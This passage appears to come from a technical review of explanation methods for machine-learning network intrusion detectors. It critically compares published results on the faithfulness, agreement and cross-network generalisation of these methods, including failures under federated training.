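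In the six settings where standard LIME was perfectly repeatable, the protocol-aware version averaged 0.575. El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise this drop, but in the other six settings average repeatability rose from 0.31 to 0.58. The perfect scores are also a little suspicious. Standard LIME scored exactly 1 for every kind of detector on two datasets and at most 0.52 on the other two. Reusing a random seed in every run would produce perfect scores, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't report their seeds or the number of repeats. The experiment shows that a score of 1 depends on how LIME builds its copies, but it doesn't show that valid inputs make LIME less repeatable.

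The faithfulness score changed sign in 5 of the 12 comparisons, including all four for the deep network. In four of the five it went from positive to negative, so valid inputs seem to have made LIME worse. However, the deletion test creates impossible flows. If every packet in a flow has 1,400 bytes and the test replaces the largest packet size with an average of 500, the flow's largest packet becomes smaller than its smallest. Standard LIME may do well on this test partly because it is also fitted to the detector's behavior on impossible flows.

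The choice of inputs also changed how the methods ranked on faithfulness. Averaged over the four datasets, the scores for the deep network were 0.63 for SHAP, 0.57 for Integrated Gradients, 0.51 for DeepLIFT and 0.28 for LIME. With the protocol-aware versions, SHAP still led with 0.62, but DeepLIFT (0.54) overtook Integrated Gradients (0.43), and LIME fell to −0.07.

For the robustness test, El-Mahmoud and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves every feature a small step in the direction that hurts the classifier most. They repaired the resulting flows and compared the attributions before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical proportions and 0 for unrelated ones. These are the averages over the four datasets, with the step as a share of each feature's range:

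| Method | Step of 1%, standard | Step of 1%, protocol-aware | Step of 10%, standard | Step of 10%, protocol-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.20 | 0.81 | −0.07 | 0.52 |

The protocol-aware versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were the most robust to the attack. But at a step of 10%, the attack changed the classification of 51.5% of the flows that the detector had classified correctly. A faithful explanation should change when the classification does, and the averages mix these flows with flows whose classification stayed the same.

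The audit does not measure how often the standard methods produce impossible inputs, so the size of the original problem is unknown. It also changes the sampling and the repair together, so it cannot isolate the effect of valid inputs.

### Tests of methods that use the network's internals

Earlier evaluations took the inputs as given and compared the methods on several tests at once. Arreche, Guntur and Roberts (2024), in *E-XAI*, evaluated SHAP and LIME with six measures on three datasets and seven kinds of model. They concluded that both methods still needed improvement on all six measures before use in production.

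In a follow-up, *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, Arreche and Abdallah (2025) applied the same measures to three methods that use a neural network's weights: Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs so that the total stays the same. Their version of DeepLIFT comes from the SHAP software, so it is really Deep SHAP. The datasets were NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS2017 and RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, which includes live traffic from a Romanian education network.

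For a single flow, all three methods gave the same top features every time. The global rankings were less stable. On CIC-IDS2017, 11 to 13 of the top 20 features appeared in all three runs, depending on the method. An engineer using such a ranking to choose which features to delete could get a noticeably different list from a second run.

In their deletion test, Arreche and Abdallah removed the top-ranked features and retrained the network. On CIC-IDS2017, accuracy fell from about 0.85 to 0.79 with the rankings from Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, but stayed level or rose with LRP's ranking. They suggest that all the features contribute about equally, which would make any ranking nearly meaningless on this dataset. Another explanation is that accuracy had little room to fall, because about four in five flows in CIC-IDS2017 are harmless and a model that never raises an alert would have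 an accuracy of about 0.80.

They also changed the two highest-ranked features step by step in 100 flows per class and recorded whether the predicted class changed. For some of the classes, the table gives the share of flows whose predicted class changed.

| Dataset and class | Deep SHAP | Integrated Gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, port scan | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| CIC-IDS2017, port scan | 98% | 31% | 0% |
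| CIC-IDS2017, denial of service | 43% | 83% | 97% |
| NSL-KDD, denial of service | 3% | 3% | 22% |

For port scans, the best method on one dataset was the worst on the other, so a team can't pick a method from a published ranking and expect it to do as well on its own traffic. The test can also pass a wrong explanation, because changing a feature may alter the class even if the feature had nothing to do with the original decision, and it can fail a correct one, because two features are often too few to change a decision that rests on many.

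Arreche and Abdallah's last test adapts an attack that other researchers devised against LIME and SHAP. The attacker builds a model that bases its decisions on one feature but produces explanations that show an unrelated one. The attacker can exploit impossible inputs, because a model that can tell artificial copies from real flows can treat the two differently. All three methods resisted the attack better than SHAP and LIME had in most of the earlier experiments, but none was immune. With LRP on NSL-KDD, the feature that decided the outcome appeared among the top three less than 10% of the time. Arreche and Abdallah advise against using any of the three methods in production yet.

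### How often methods agree

In *Agree to disagree*, Dietz, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) compared six explanation methods on five models and three datasets. They reduced each dataset to ten features and compared the five that each method ranked highest. Two random lists of five out of ten would share 2.5 features on average, so only a larger overlap would indicate agreement beyond chance. Some methods agreed closely and others differed widely.

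The table shows the top features for one randomly chosen flow from the CIDDS-01 dataset of flow records. The model is a neural network with a macro-F1 of 0.993. Saliency, one of the methods, uses the raw gradient at the flow itself.

| Method | Five highest-ranked features, in order |
|---|---|
| SHAP | FIN flag, SYN flag, type of service, PSH flag, UDP |
| LIME | Type of service, UDP, RST flag, FIN flag, PSH flag |
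| Saliency | Duration, type of service, packets, RST flag, UDP |
| Integrated Gradients | FIN flag, SYN flag, packets, TCP, ACK flag |
| DeepLIFT | FIN flag, SYN flag, packets, ACK flag, TCP |

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT chose the same five features, and SHAP and LIME shared four. LIME and Integrated Gradients shared only one, which is below the chance level. Some of this disagreement is less serious than it looks. A flow that uses TCP does not use UDP, so the "TCP" and "UDP" columns carry nearly the same information.

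El-Mahmoud and colleagues found similarly weak agreement among 12 combinations of detector and method. The average rank correlation between pairs of combinations was 0.26 to 0.31, depending on the dataset. Many pairs explain different detectors, which may rely on different features, so some disagreement is legitimate. But LIME and SHAP also disagreed when explaining the same deep network on NSL-KDD, with a correlation of −0.14. Protocol-aware DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.97 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but they start from the same baseline, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

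Kumar and Thing (2024) compared SHAP with TRUSTEE, which imitates a detector with a decision tree, on four deep detectors and two attack datasets. The agreement between the two methods was 0.381 for HorusEye, 0.167 for Kitsune and 0 for ENIDrift. Kumar and Thing count the results for Kitsune and ENIDrift as conflicts. They could not measure agreement for the fourth detector, HELAD.

The agreement for HorusEye is not reassuring either, because the tree's fidelity, measured as R², was negative. This means the tree imitated the detector worse than always guessing the detector's average output would. For Kitsune, low agreement may partly reflect its features, which are 23 measurements repeated over five time windows. A tree can pick a packet count from one window while SHAP spreads the credit over all five, and both could be reasonable. Kumar and Thing are also inconsistent about which of the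 two methods is more stable, so their results don't settle which to trust when the methods conflict.

### Agreement with analysts

*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on alerts from a working network. Its model is an LSTM that sorts alerts from the signature tool Suricata into important and irrelevant ones, but does not detect attacks itself. The study used 60 days of human-labelled alerts from Tallinn University of Technology, and the model made 15 mistakes on 4,000 test alerts.

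The university's security analysts named five features they use to judge an alert. Two are the signature's number and its average matches per day. The other three come from a program that clusters alerts, and they record whether the alert is an outlier and how closely it resembles others. Kalakoti and colleagues explained 2,000 alerts with four methods. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
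|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Largest change in the explanation for nearby alerts (lower is better) | 0.362 | 0.025 | 0.177 | 0.0008 |
| Share of the analysts' five features among the method's top five | 53% | 47% | 34% | 68% |

Faithfulness here is the correlation between the summed attributions of random groups of features and the change in output when those features are replaced. The model had about 40 inputs, so five features chosen at random would include about 12% of the analysts' features on average. All four methods did much better than that, and DeepLIFT scored highest on each of these measures.

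Two of the three measures could give a perfect score to a method that ignored the model. A program that always listed the analysts' five features would score 100% on the last row and a perfect 0 for nearby alerts. Only the faithfulness score guards against this, so DeepLIFT's 0.76 is the most important number in the table. The match with the analysts is also to be expected if the people who labelled the alerts looked at these features, because a model that learned the labels well would have to use them or close substitutes. A detector trained on a staged dataset has no such reason to use the features that analysts consider important.

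El-Mahmoud and colleagues tried this kind of comparison on attack traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. For each attack, they defined a set of six to eight relevant features and counted how many appeared among an explanation method's top 15. The best result was 63%, from protocol-aware SHAP explaining a random forest's alerts on password guessing. Protocol-aware LIME averaged 6% on the deep network. If the records had 80 features, 15 chosen at random would include 19% of the relevant ones on average.

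DeepLIFT's lead did not carry over to another study either. In Kalakoti and colleagues' experiment, DeepLIFT was far more faithful than SHAP (0.76 to 0.40), but on El-Mahmoud and colleagues' deep network, standard SHAP scored higher (0.63 to 0.51). The two results don't contradict each other, because the networks, data and formulas differ, but they give little support for recommending one method in general.

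### Whether explanations have to agree to be useful

Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that two methods can disagree and both be right. If a flood raises the packet count and the byte count together, one method may point to the packet count and another to the byte count, and either would lead an analyst to the flood. If related features cause the disagreement, removing them before training should make the methods agree. Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *I Choose You*.

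They first made artificial datasets with five informative features and up to 50 extra ones, and trained random forests on ten selected features. When the extra features were exact copies, SHAP and LIME agreed best if the features were selected by grouping correlated ones and keeping one from each group. A simpler filter that scores each feature separately tended to keep a strong feature along with its copies, and agreement then fell below the level reached with random selection.

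On three intrusion datasets, feature selection sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it, and the gains over using every feature were modest. Related features therefore explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. The results on artificial data are also a reason not to pursue agreement for its own sake. When all the extra features were informative, choosing ten at random gave the best agreement on the order of the features, but the model's accuracy dropped sharply. Dietz and colleagues suspect that the methods agreed because one strong feature stood out among weak ones.

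Some of the disagreement between explanations must come from explanations that describe the model badly, unless the faithfulness tests are at fault. Valid explanations should all do reasonably well on these tests, but some did poorly. On Kalakoti and colleagues' alerts, scores for the same model ranged from 0.18 to 0.76. On the deep network for NSL-KDD, standard LIME scored −0.05 and also disagreed with SHAP.

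Defenders of explanations have a stronger case when someone checks the explanation afterwards. TRUSTEE's tree for the VPN classifier did not capture everything the network used, but it pointed to the file header, and Jacobs and colleagues confirmed the problem by altering those bytes. An engineer can use an imperfect explanation as a suggestion to test. An analyst with a queue of alerts usually has no time for such experiments, so she needs explanations that are accurate without further testing.

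### Evidence that would settle the matter

The cleanest experiment would use detectors whose scoring rules are known in advance. A researcher could score real flows with a fixed formula, for example one that raises the score only if the SYN rate and the duration are both high, then check which explanation methods identify those two features and how often they add others. Adding correlated columns that the formula ignores would show whether a method credits a substitute. Such a detector is simpler than a neural network, so a good result would be necessary for trusting a method but not sufficient.

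The best available test of explanations for a trained network is to change the traffic itself. Replacing one column of a record can break the links between columns, but if an engineer spaces out the packets of a recorded attack and runs them through the flow meter again, all the features change together, as they would on a real network. Each explanation method would have to predict beforehand which changes will lower the detector's score. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish between whether an altered flow obeys the rules, whether it resembles flows seen in practice, and whether someone can produce it from actual packets, but their audit enforces only the first standard.

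Such a study would also need a random ranking of features as a control, repeated training runs with different seeds, and a count of the impossible inputs each explanation method creates. It should report separately the flows whose classification changed. If one method still predicted the detector's behaviour well on several networks and datasets, its disagreements with other methods would matter much less.

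## Whether detectors and their explanations carry over to other networks

A faithful explanation is of little use if the detector stops working on a different network. Most researchers never test for this, because their training and test data come from the same network. Some train and test a design on each of two datasets and call the result generalisation. For example, *From Detection to Response* (2026) reports accuracies of 99.84% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 95.30% on UNSW-NB15 as evidence of "strong generalization capability". These results show that one design can learn two datasets, but not that a detector trained on one works on the other. In a cross-network test, researchers train a detector on traffic from one network and test it on traffic from another, without further training.

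### How networks differ

A detector learns what harmless traffic looks like from the devices on its training network. Office traffic is irregular because it depends on when people browse and copy files. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (Bhilwarawala, Rongmei and colleagues, 2026) describes traffic from home and other small connected devices as constrained and bursty. Industrial devices use protocols such as Modbus and MQTT on a strict schedule, so an irregular gap between messages that is normal in an office could be a sign of an attack in a factory.

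Medical networks vary even within one building. Haider, Shah and colleagues (2026) write in *Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* that an intensive care unit produces mostly monitoring traffic, while an emergency department exchanges a lot of device configuration data. Many medical devices have only 64 to 512 MB of memory, and privacy law restricts sending their data elsewhere for analysis. Wi-Fi detectors often read radio frames, which have fields that flow records lack, such as the channel.

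The recording tools differ too. Bhilwarawala and colleagues listed 46 flow features and counted how many of them each of five datasets actually measures.

| Dataset | Traffic | Recording tool | Features available, of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Office-type machines | CICFlowMeter | 43 |
| CICIoT2023 | 105 connected devices | CICFlowMeter | 40 |
| Bot-IoT | Botnet attacks | Argus, which records sessions | 18 |
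| Edge-IIoTset | Industrial devices | Wireshark, which records packets | 10 |
| N-BaIoT | Connected devices infected with malware | Kitsune's feature extractor | 7 |

They fill the missing features with zeros instead of estimating them, but the pattern of zeros reveals which dataset a record came from, and a neural network could learn to use it.

Similar attack names can also refer to different attacks in different datasets. *DI-NIDS* (2022) points out that "DoS" in UNSW-NB15 and "DoS attacks-Slowloris" in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are completely different kinds of attack. The mix of traffic varies too. In the dataset versions used in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Layeghy and Portmann, 2022), harmless flows make up 96% of UNSW-NB15, 88% of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 36% of TON_IoT (a dataset of connected devices) and 0.4% of Bot-IoT.

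### Early tests between similar networks

Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, tested four classifiers on CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and a corrected version of each. Transfer between the two networks should be fairly easy, because the same institute made both, with similar attacks and the same method of simulating users. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 is no better than guessing), averaged over four tests within a dataset and four across networks.

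| Model | Same dataset | Other network | Range on the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.15 to 0.60 |
| Decision tree | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.36 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.09 to 0.44 |
| XGBoost | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.42 |

Cantone and colleagues report an overall cross-network average of 0.29, but their individual results average 0.27. The reported figure is higher because they treated the one negative score as positive.

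Transfer also depended on the type of attack and on which dataset was used for training. Detectors trained on password guessing against file-transfer servers in CIC-IDS2017 worked very well on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but those trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 scored below 0.01 on CIC-IDS2017. No model transferred well for web attacks, infiltration or Slowhttptest. Campos likewise found that models trained on one benchmark performed poorly on a closely related one.

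*The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) tested detectors on attacks from other networks but kept the harmless traffic from each detector's own network. The detectors missed most of the attacks, but one trained on TON_IoT found botnet traffic with an F1 of 82%, even though its training data contained none. Because the harmless traffic stayed the same, the test couldn't show whether false alarms would rise on another network.

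### Scores that a constant alarm would match

A detector that fails to transfer to another network can still have a high F1 if most of the test flows are attacks. A detector that flags every flow has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of attacks, *p*, so its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*). If 78% of the test flows are attacks, its F1 is 0.88, even though it cannot tell attacks from benign traffic.

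Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, trained three models on UNSW-NB15 and tested them on TON_IoT, then did the reverse. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the random forest had an accuracy of 95.1% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON_IoT. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.

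| Trained on | Tested on | Model | F1 | Attacks flagged | Harmless flows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | Random forest | 0.490 | 38% | 62% |
| UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | Logistic regression | 0.875 | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |
| UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | Naive Bayes | 0.102 | 5% | 2% |
| TON_IoT | UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.527 | 53% | 84% |
| TON_IoT | UNSW-NB15 | Logistic regression | 0.490 | 46% | 76% |
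| TON_IoT | UNSW-NB15 | Naive Bayes | 0.057 | 3% | 4% |

Logistic regression, the easiest of these models to interpret, appears to transfer well in one direction only because it flagged nearly every flow. The random forest did worse than guessing in both directions because it flagged harmless flows more often than attacks.

Part of the fall may come from using fewer features. The two datasets share only seven (duration, protocol, service, and the bytes and packets in each direction), while the tests within a dataset used the full set. Hossain and colleagues don't test the seven features within one dataset, so they can't separate the effect of losing features from the effect of changing networks. They also replaced protocol and service names with numbers, and don't state whether both datasets used the same numbering. If not, the number for TCP in one dataset could mean UDP in the other.

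Bhilwarawala and colleagues built the BRIDGE benchmark from their five datasets. In BRIDGE, a detector is trained on four of the datasets and tested on the fifth. Their own detector, TCH-Net, which combines convolutional, recurrent and transformer layers, had an F1 of 0.83 when training and test data came from all five datasets, but a mean F1 of 0.56 on datasets it had not seen. A ROC-AUC of 0.5 in the table corresponds to guessing.

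| Dataset left out | F1 | Matthews coefficient | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.313 | −0.545 | 0.051 |
| CICIoT2023 | 0.601 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| Bot-IoT (38 test records) | 0.593 | 0.089 | 0.569 |
| Edge-IIoTset | 0.679 | 0.252 | 0.684 |
| N-BaIoT | 0.602 | 0.000 | 0.817 |
| Mean | 0.558 | −0.041 | 0.453 |

Bhilwarawala and colleagues propose a mean F1 of 0.56 as a baseline. But about 43% of the records in BRIDGE are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would score about 0.60. TCH-Net almost certainly did flag everything on CICIoT2023 and N-BaIoT, because a coefficient of exactly zero in both runs means that it gave every example the same label. Five simpler deep networks did even worse, with mean F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.47. TCH-Net's mean ROC-AUC of 0.45 is a better summary than its F1, and it means that TCH-Net could not tell attacks from harmless traffic on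 an unfamiliar network.

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained a decision tree, which is a readable model, and three small neural networks on Edge-IIoTset. They tested all four on Gotham, which contains traffic from 104 connected devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from an industrial control testbed. The datasets share few fields, so every model used 16 yes/no features: the protocol, four TCP flags, and the group each port belongs to (none, well-known, registered or dynamic). The table uses each network's natural mix of traffic, and the shares of harmless traffic are calculated from the reported scores.

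| Model | F1 on Edge-IIoTset | F1 on Gotham | Gotham: attacks / harmless flagged | F1 on WUSTL | WUSTL: attacks / harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 57% / 56% | 0.134 | 98% / 99% |
| Feed-forward | 0.972 | 0.253 | 58% / 36% | 0.104 | 74% / 99% |
| Convolutional | 0.971 | 0.192 | 46% / 39% | 0.102 | 73% / 98% |
| LSTM | 0.971 | 0.275 | 61% / 34% | 0.093 | 67% / 99% |

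Four models that were indistinguishable on their original dataset behaved quite differently from one another on Gotham, and none was usable. On WUSTL, they flagged nearly all harmless traffic as attacks. WUSTL records no TCP flags, so Hakim and colleagues set those four features to zero, which may explain some of the failure.

Hakim and colleagues also report WUSTL results on a sample with a larger share of attacks, where the decision tree's F1 was 0.530 instead of 0.134. The tree behaved almost the same on both samples, flagging about 99% of harmless records, and only the mix of traffic differed. Cross-network scores should therefore be reported with a false-positive rate.

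### What explanations add

Explanations can show why a transfer failed. Hakim and colleagues computed SHAP values for the decision tree and the feed-forward network, and the five most important features in each were all port groups. The tree's top feature was "no destination port". It applies to 40.5% of the attack records in Edge-IIoTset, but only 0.42% of those in Gotham and 0.09% of those in WUSTL, so the tree's main sign of an attack was nearly absent from attacks in the other two datasets.

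Hakim and colleagues replaced exact port numbers with groups to stop the models from memorising ports, but the models relied on the groups instead. Removing ports doesn't solve the problem either. Hakim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bilal and colleagues that left out all addresses and ports, and macro-F1 still fell by up to 30 percentage points between networks.

Layeghy and Portmann gave the earliest detailed analysis of this kind. They trained four supervised models on each of four datasets, tested each on the other three, and compared the SHAP values. Their best-known success was Extra Trees, a tree ensemble, which reached an F1 of 94.8% on Bot-IoT after training on UNSW-NB15. The SHAP values showed that the model essentially applied one rule, treating flows with a high maximum time-to-live as attacks, which is the known shortcut in UNSW-NB15. The same research group made both datasets,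 so the model may have learned a quirk of the laboratory rather than features of attacks. When trained on Bot-IoT and tested on UNSW-NB15, the model associated almost every time-to-live value with harmless traffic, and its F1 was 4.9%.

The success is also doubtful because 99.6% of the Bot-IoT flows are attacks, so a detector that flagged every flow would have an F1 of 0.998 there. Across all twelve transfers, such a detector would average about 0.52, assuming that F1 refers to the attack class, as the scores suggest. The four models averaged between 0.19 and 0.37. When trained on Bot-IoT, three of them had identical scores to two decimals on every other dataset, which suggests that they had all learned the same crude rule.

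In these cases the explanations were useful because an engineer used them to diagnose a detector that had already failed. Predicting a failure is harder. She can check whether the top-ranked features behave the same way in her own harmless traffic, but she can only measure the rate of "no destination port" among attacks from attacks on her network, and she may have recorded very few.

### Whether the highest-ranked features stay the same

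A detector's explanations usually change when it moves to another network. One reason is that the same detector can rely on different features when the traffic changes. Layeghy and Portmann's feed-forward network, trained on Bot-IoT, relied most on the protocol when they tested it on that dataset. On UNSW-NB15, it relied most on the flow's duration, and the protocol fell to fifth place. A feature that hardly varies on one network can't explain differences between its flows, so a faithful SHAP ranking should change.

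The other reason is that detectors trained on different networks learn different features. Cantone and colleagues ranked features by how well they predict the label without repeating one another. Although the CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 networks are unusually alike, their top 20 features have only eight in common, compared with about five expected by chance, and their top fives share only the count of ACK flags. Neupane and colleagues similarly describe how the most important features in SHAP rankings varied across three datasets because each contains different attacks.

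A feature ranking can be stable on one network and still be a poor guide to another. In *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kılıç and Şengül (2026) trained a random forest and XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017 and got nearly the same top 20 features from 400 flows as from 10,000. But on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the random forest's macro-F1 fell from about 0.90 to 0.127 and XGBoost's to 0.119. If the test used all eight of the study's classes, labelling every flow harmless would score about 0.11.

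Kılıç and Şengül then used the explanations to try to improve the detectors. Retraining the random forest on features chosen with SHAP raised its macro-F1 from 0.127 to 0.166, and removing the port as well raised it to 0.207. XGBoost did not improve. The forest's gain supports the view that explanations can improve a detector, and removing the port seems to be the right kind of change, but the forest was still of no practical use on the second network.

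### A common feature set

If recording tools cause part of the trouble, one remedy is for every network to record the same features. The usual candidate is NetFlow, a format that many routers already use to export flow records. Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021), in *Evaluating Standard Feature Sets Towards Increased Generalisability and Explainability*, compared a NetFlow feature set with CICFlowMeter's on three datasets and found that detection was better with NetFlow. Neupane and colleagues describe the gain as minor, though NetFlow gave far fewer false alarms in many of the tests. The experiment did not test whether a detector trained on one network works on another.

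Layeghy and Portmann tested supervised models on four datasets with the same 43 NetFlow features, and the models still lost an average of 56 percentage points of F1 on an unfamiliar network. A common format makes cross-network tests possible, but it still includes features that models can use as shortcuts, such as time-to-live. The published NetFlow files also pool all flows without preserving the order of recording, so Campos could not use them to hold out whole attack campaigns.

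### Recalibration and local samples

Sometimes a detector ranks traffic well on a new network but has the wrong cut-off. On N-BaIoT, for example, TCH-Net labelled all traffic an attack, but its ROC-AUC of 0.82 means it usually scored attacks higher than harmless traffic. Raising the cut-off would have made it useful there, but not on CIC-IDS2017, where it scored attacks lower than harmless traffic 95% of the time.

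Rules are easier to recalibrate because each has its own threshold. DeepWeave sets its thresholds at quantiles of harmless traffic, so a team could recompute them from its own traffic without labelled attacks. If 99.5% of harmless flows stay below 100 SYN packets per second in an office but below 20 in a quiet factory, lowering the threshold to 20 for the factory keeps that condition's false-positive rate at 0.5%. However, attacks in the factory may also stay below 20, and a condition such as "destination port 8080" has no threshold to adjust.

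A team with some labelled local traffic can retrain its models. Hakim and colleagues held out half of their Gotham sample for testing and retrained the models on growing shares of the other half.

| Model | F1 with no local data | 5% (2,961 records) | 25% (14,805 records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.170 | No improvement | 0.638 |
| LSTM | About 0.28 | 0.585 | 0.429 |
| Feed-forward | 0.264 | Little change | 0.289 |
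| Convolutional | About 0.19 | No improvement | No improvement |

The decision tree gained the most, but the comparison isn't equal because Hakim and colleagues retrained it on the original data plus the new records, while the neural networks continued training on the new records alone. They suspect that the LSTM declined after 5% because they recomputed the class weights for each sample, but they did not test this.

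Even a sample of nearly 3,000 labelled records can be hard to get, because someone has to label them and some must be attacks on the local network. A hospital with no known intrusions can't supply those. Anomaly detectors avoid this problem because they can train on harmless traffic, which every network has. Layeghy and Portmann found that their scores fell less between networks than those of supervised models, by 28 percentage points against 56, but started much lower. The study also trained the anomaly detectors on another network's harmless traffic, which a team with its own recordings would have no reason to do.

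### Training across sites without sharing traffic

Federated learning lets several sites train one detector while each keeps its traffic to itself. Each site trains a copy on its own data and sends only the model's weights to a server. The standard method, FedAvg, combines them as

w = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k,

where w_k is the set of weights from site *k*, n_k is its number of training records and n is the total. The server sends the average back, and the cycle repeats.

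Cantone and colleagues summarise an experiment with two sites, one holding UNSW-NB15 and the other Bot-IoT. Models trained only on Bot-IoT had an average F1 of 9.4% on UNSW-NB15. A federated model reached 91.1%, compared with 95.6% for models trained on the merged traffic, so keeping the data apart lowered F1 by about 4.5 points. But both networks took part in the training, and Cantone and colleagues note that none of the federated studies they reviewed tested the shared model on an outside network.

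Averaging also works poorly when the sites differ a lot, because the average of weights that suit a factory and weights that suit an office may suit neither. *XAI-SOH-FL* (Aslam, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by averaging weights only across similar sites, and adds explanations. It extends an earlier system, SOH-FL, and adapts a detector to one site, or gateway, in six steps.

1. Gateways train small convolutional networks on their own traffic.
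2. An autoencoder compresses each gateway's data to ten numbers in a way that preserves how similar the gateways are to one another.
3. The server selects the set S of gateways whose similarity score exceeds a threshold τ, and averages their models: m = (1/|S|) × Σ m_j. SOH-FL always takes a fixed number of models, γ, instead.
4. The averaged model labels a small sample of the target gateway's traffic, about 8 to 12 flows, so nobody has to label them by hand.
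5. The gateway fine-tunes a shared starting model on this sample.
6. Kernel SHAP explains the finished model, using 100 flows from the test data for comparison.

Aslam and colleagues tested this on CIC-IDS2017 with nine simulated gateways.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Training rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gateway alone | 78.42% | 0.74 | 1 |
| FedAvg | 84.15% | 0.81 | 15 |
| SOH-FL | 92.38% | 0.89 | 6 |
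| XAI-SOH-FL | 94.12% | 0.92 | 6 |

The gain of 1.74 points over SOH-FL can't come from SHAP, so it must come from choosing the gateways differently or from chance. Aslam and colleagues also put the benefit of the adaptive choice at 0.3 to 0.5 points, and a third comparison ends at 92.2% against 91.4%. They report no variation between runs, and they plot γ at values between 0.38 and 0.58 although it is a number of models. The evidence for the improvement is therefore weak, though the large gap between training alone and training together is more convincing.

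The nine gateways all draw their traffic from a single recording, made with the same machines, flow meter and attack tools, so they don't represent nine networks either. Each holds six of the recording's nine classes. Aslam and colleagues also dropped every attack with fewer than 5,000 samples. The test shows that sites can compensate for attacks missing from their own data, which is useful, but it doesn't show that one detector would work for both an office and a factory.

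### Why an explanation of the shared model may not fit one site

In Aslam and colleagues' SHAP analysis, flow duration ranks far ahead of the other features. They suggest that administrators turn this ranking into rules, such as an alert on flows longer than some threshold, but acknowledge that feature importance from a shared model may not reflect local traffic. They address this by computing SHAP after adaptation, but they present one ranking for the whole system rather than one for each gateway.

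The comparison flows make a large difference. For a linear score with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the flow's value and the average value. Suppose a shared detector adds 0.01 to the score for each second of duration. The average flow lasts 40 seconds across all sites, but 300 seconds in a factory whose controllers keep their connections open. For an ordinary 300-second factory flow, the two possible comparisons give

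- against all sites: 0.01 × (300 − 40) = 2.6
- against the factory alone: 0.01 × (300 − 300) = 0

Both values are correct. The comparison with all sites shows an engineer that the shared detector treats ordinary factory traffic as suspicious, which is a reason to adapt it. An analyst in the factory would learn more from the comparison with her own network, because the comparison with all sites would keep putting "long duration" at the top of her alerts even though every connection there is long. A rule based on the shared ranking would flag most of the factory's traffic.

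The comparison with all sites also requires flows from all sites, and federated learning is supposed to keep those flows private. Aslam and colleagues could take 100 flows from the pooled test data because all their gateways were simulated. Real sites would have to share a sample, generate artificial flows or use only local ones. If each site used only its own flows, two sites could get different explanations for the same flow from the same detector.

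Haider and colleagues combine federated training with SHAP, LIME and two other explanation methods in a detector for medical devices. Its accuracy was 99.66% on CICDDoS2019, a dataset of flooding attacks, and 99.95% on TON_IoT, but neither dataset contains hospital traffic. On CICDDoS2019 the server gave each simulated site a weight of about a third (0.328 to 0.339), so the sites were probably much alike. The detector remains untested on the problem they describe, in which an intensive care unit and an emergency department have different traffic.

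### Whether readable models transfer better

In Cantone and colleagues' tests, a linear model carried over to other networks about as well, on average, as the random forest and XGBoost. Over four transfers it had both the best result, a coefficient of 0.60, and the worst, −0.15. They suggest that the best result came from a small model having less room to memorise one network. Campos's results with shallow trees suggested the same, so there is good reason to expect small models to carry over better, though the linear model's average doesn't show this.

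The other comparisons don't favour readable models either. Cantone and colleagues' decision tree transferred worst of their four models, though they allowed trees of depth 20 or more with at least 10,000 leaves, which are too large to read. Hakim and colleagues limited their tree to a depth of ten, and it was the weakest model on Gotham. It came first on WUSTL only because it flagged almost everything, and logistic regression came first in Hossain and colleagues' tests for the same reason. *Evaluating the Generalization of Machine Learning and Deep Learning* reports that a neural network transferred better than traditional classifiers. In Layeghy and Portmann's tests, the two neural networks lost less performance on average than the tree ensembles, although Extra Trees had about the same average F1 as the neural networks on unfamiliar networks.

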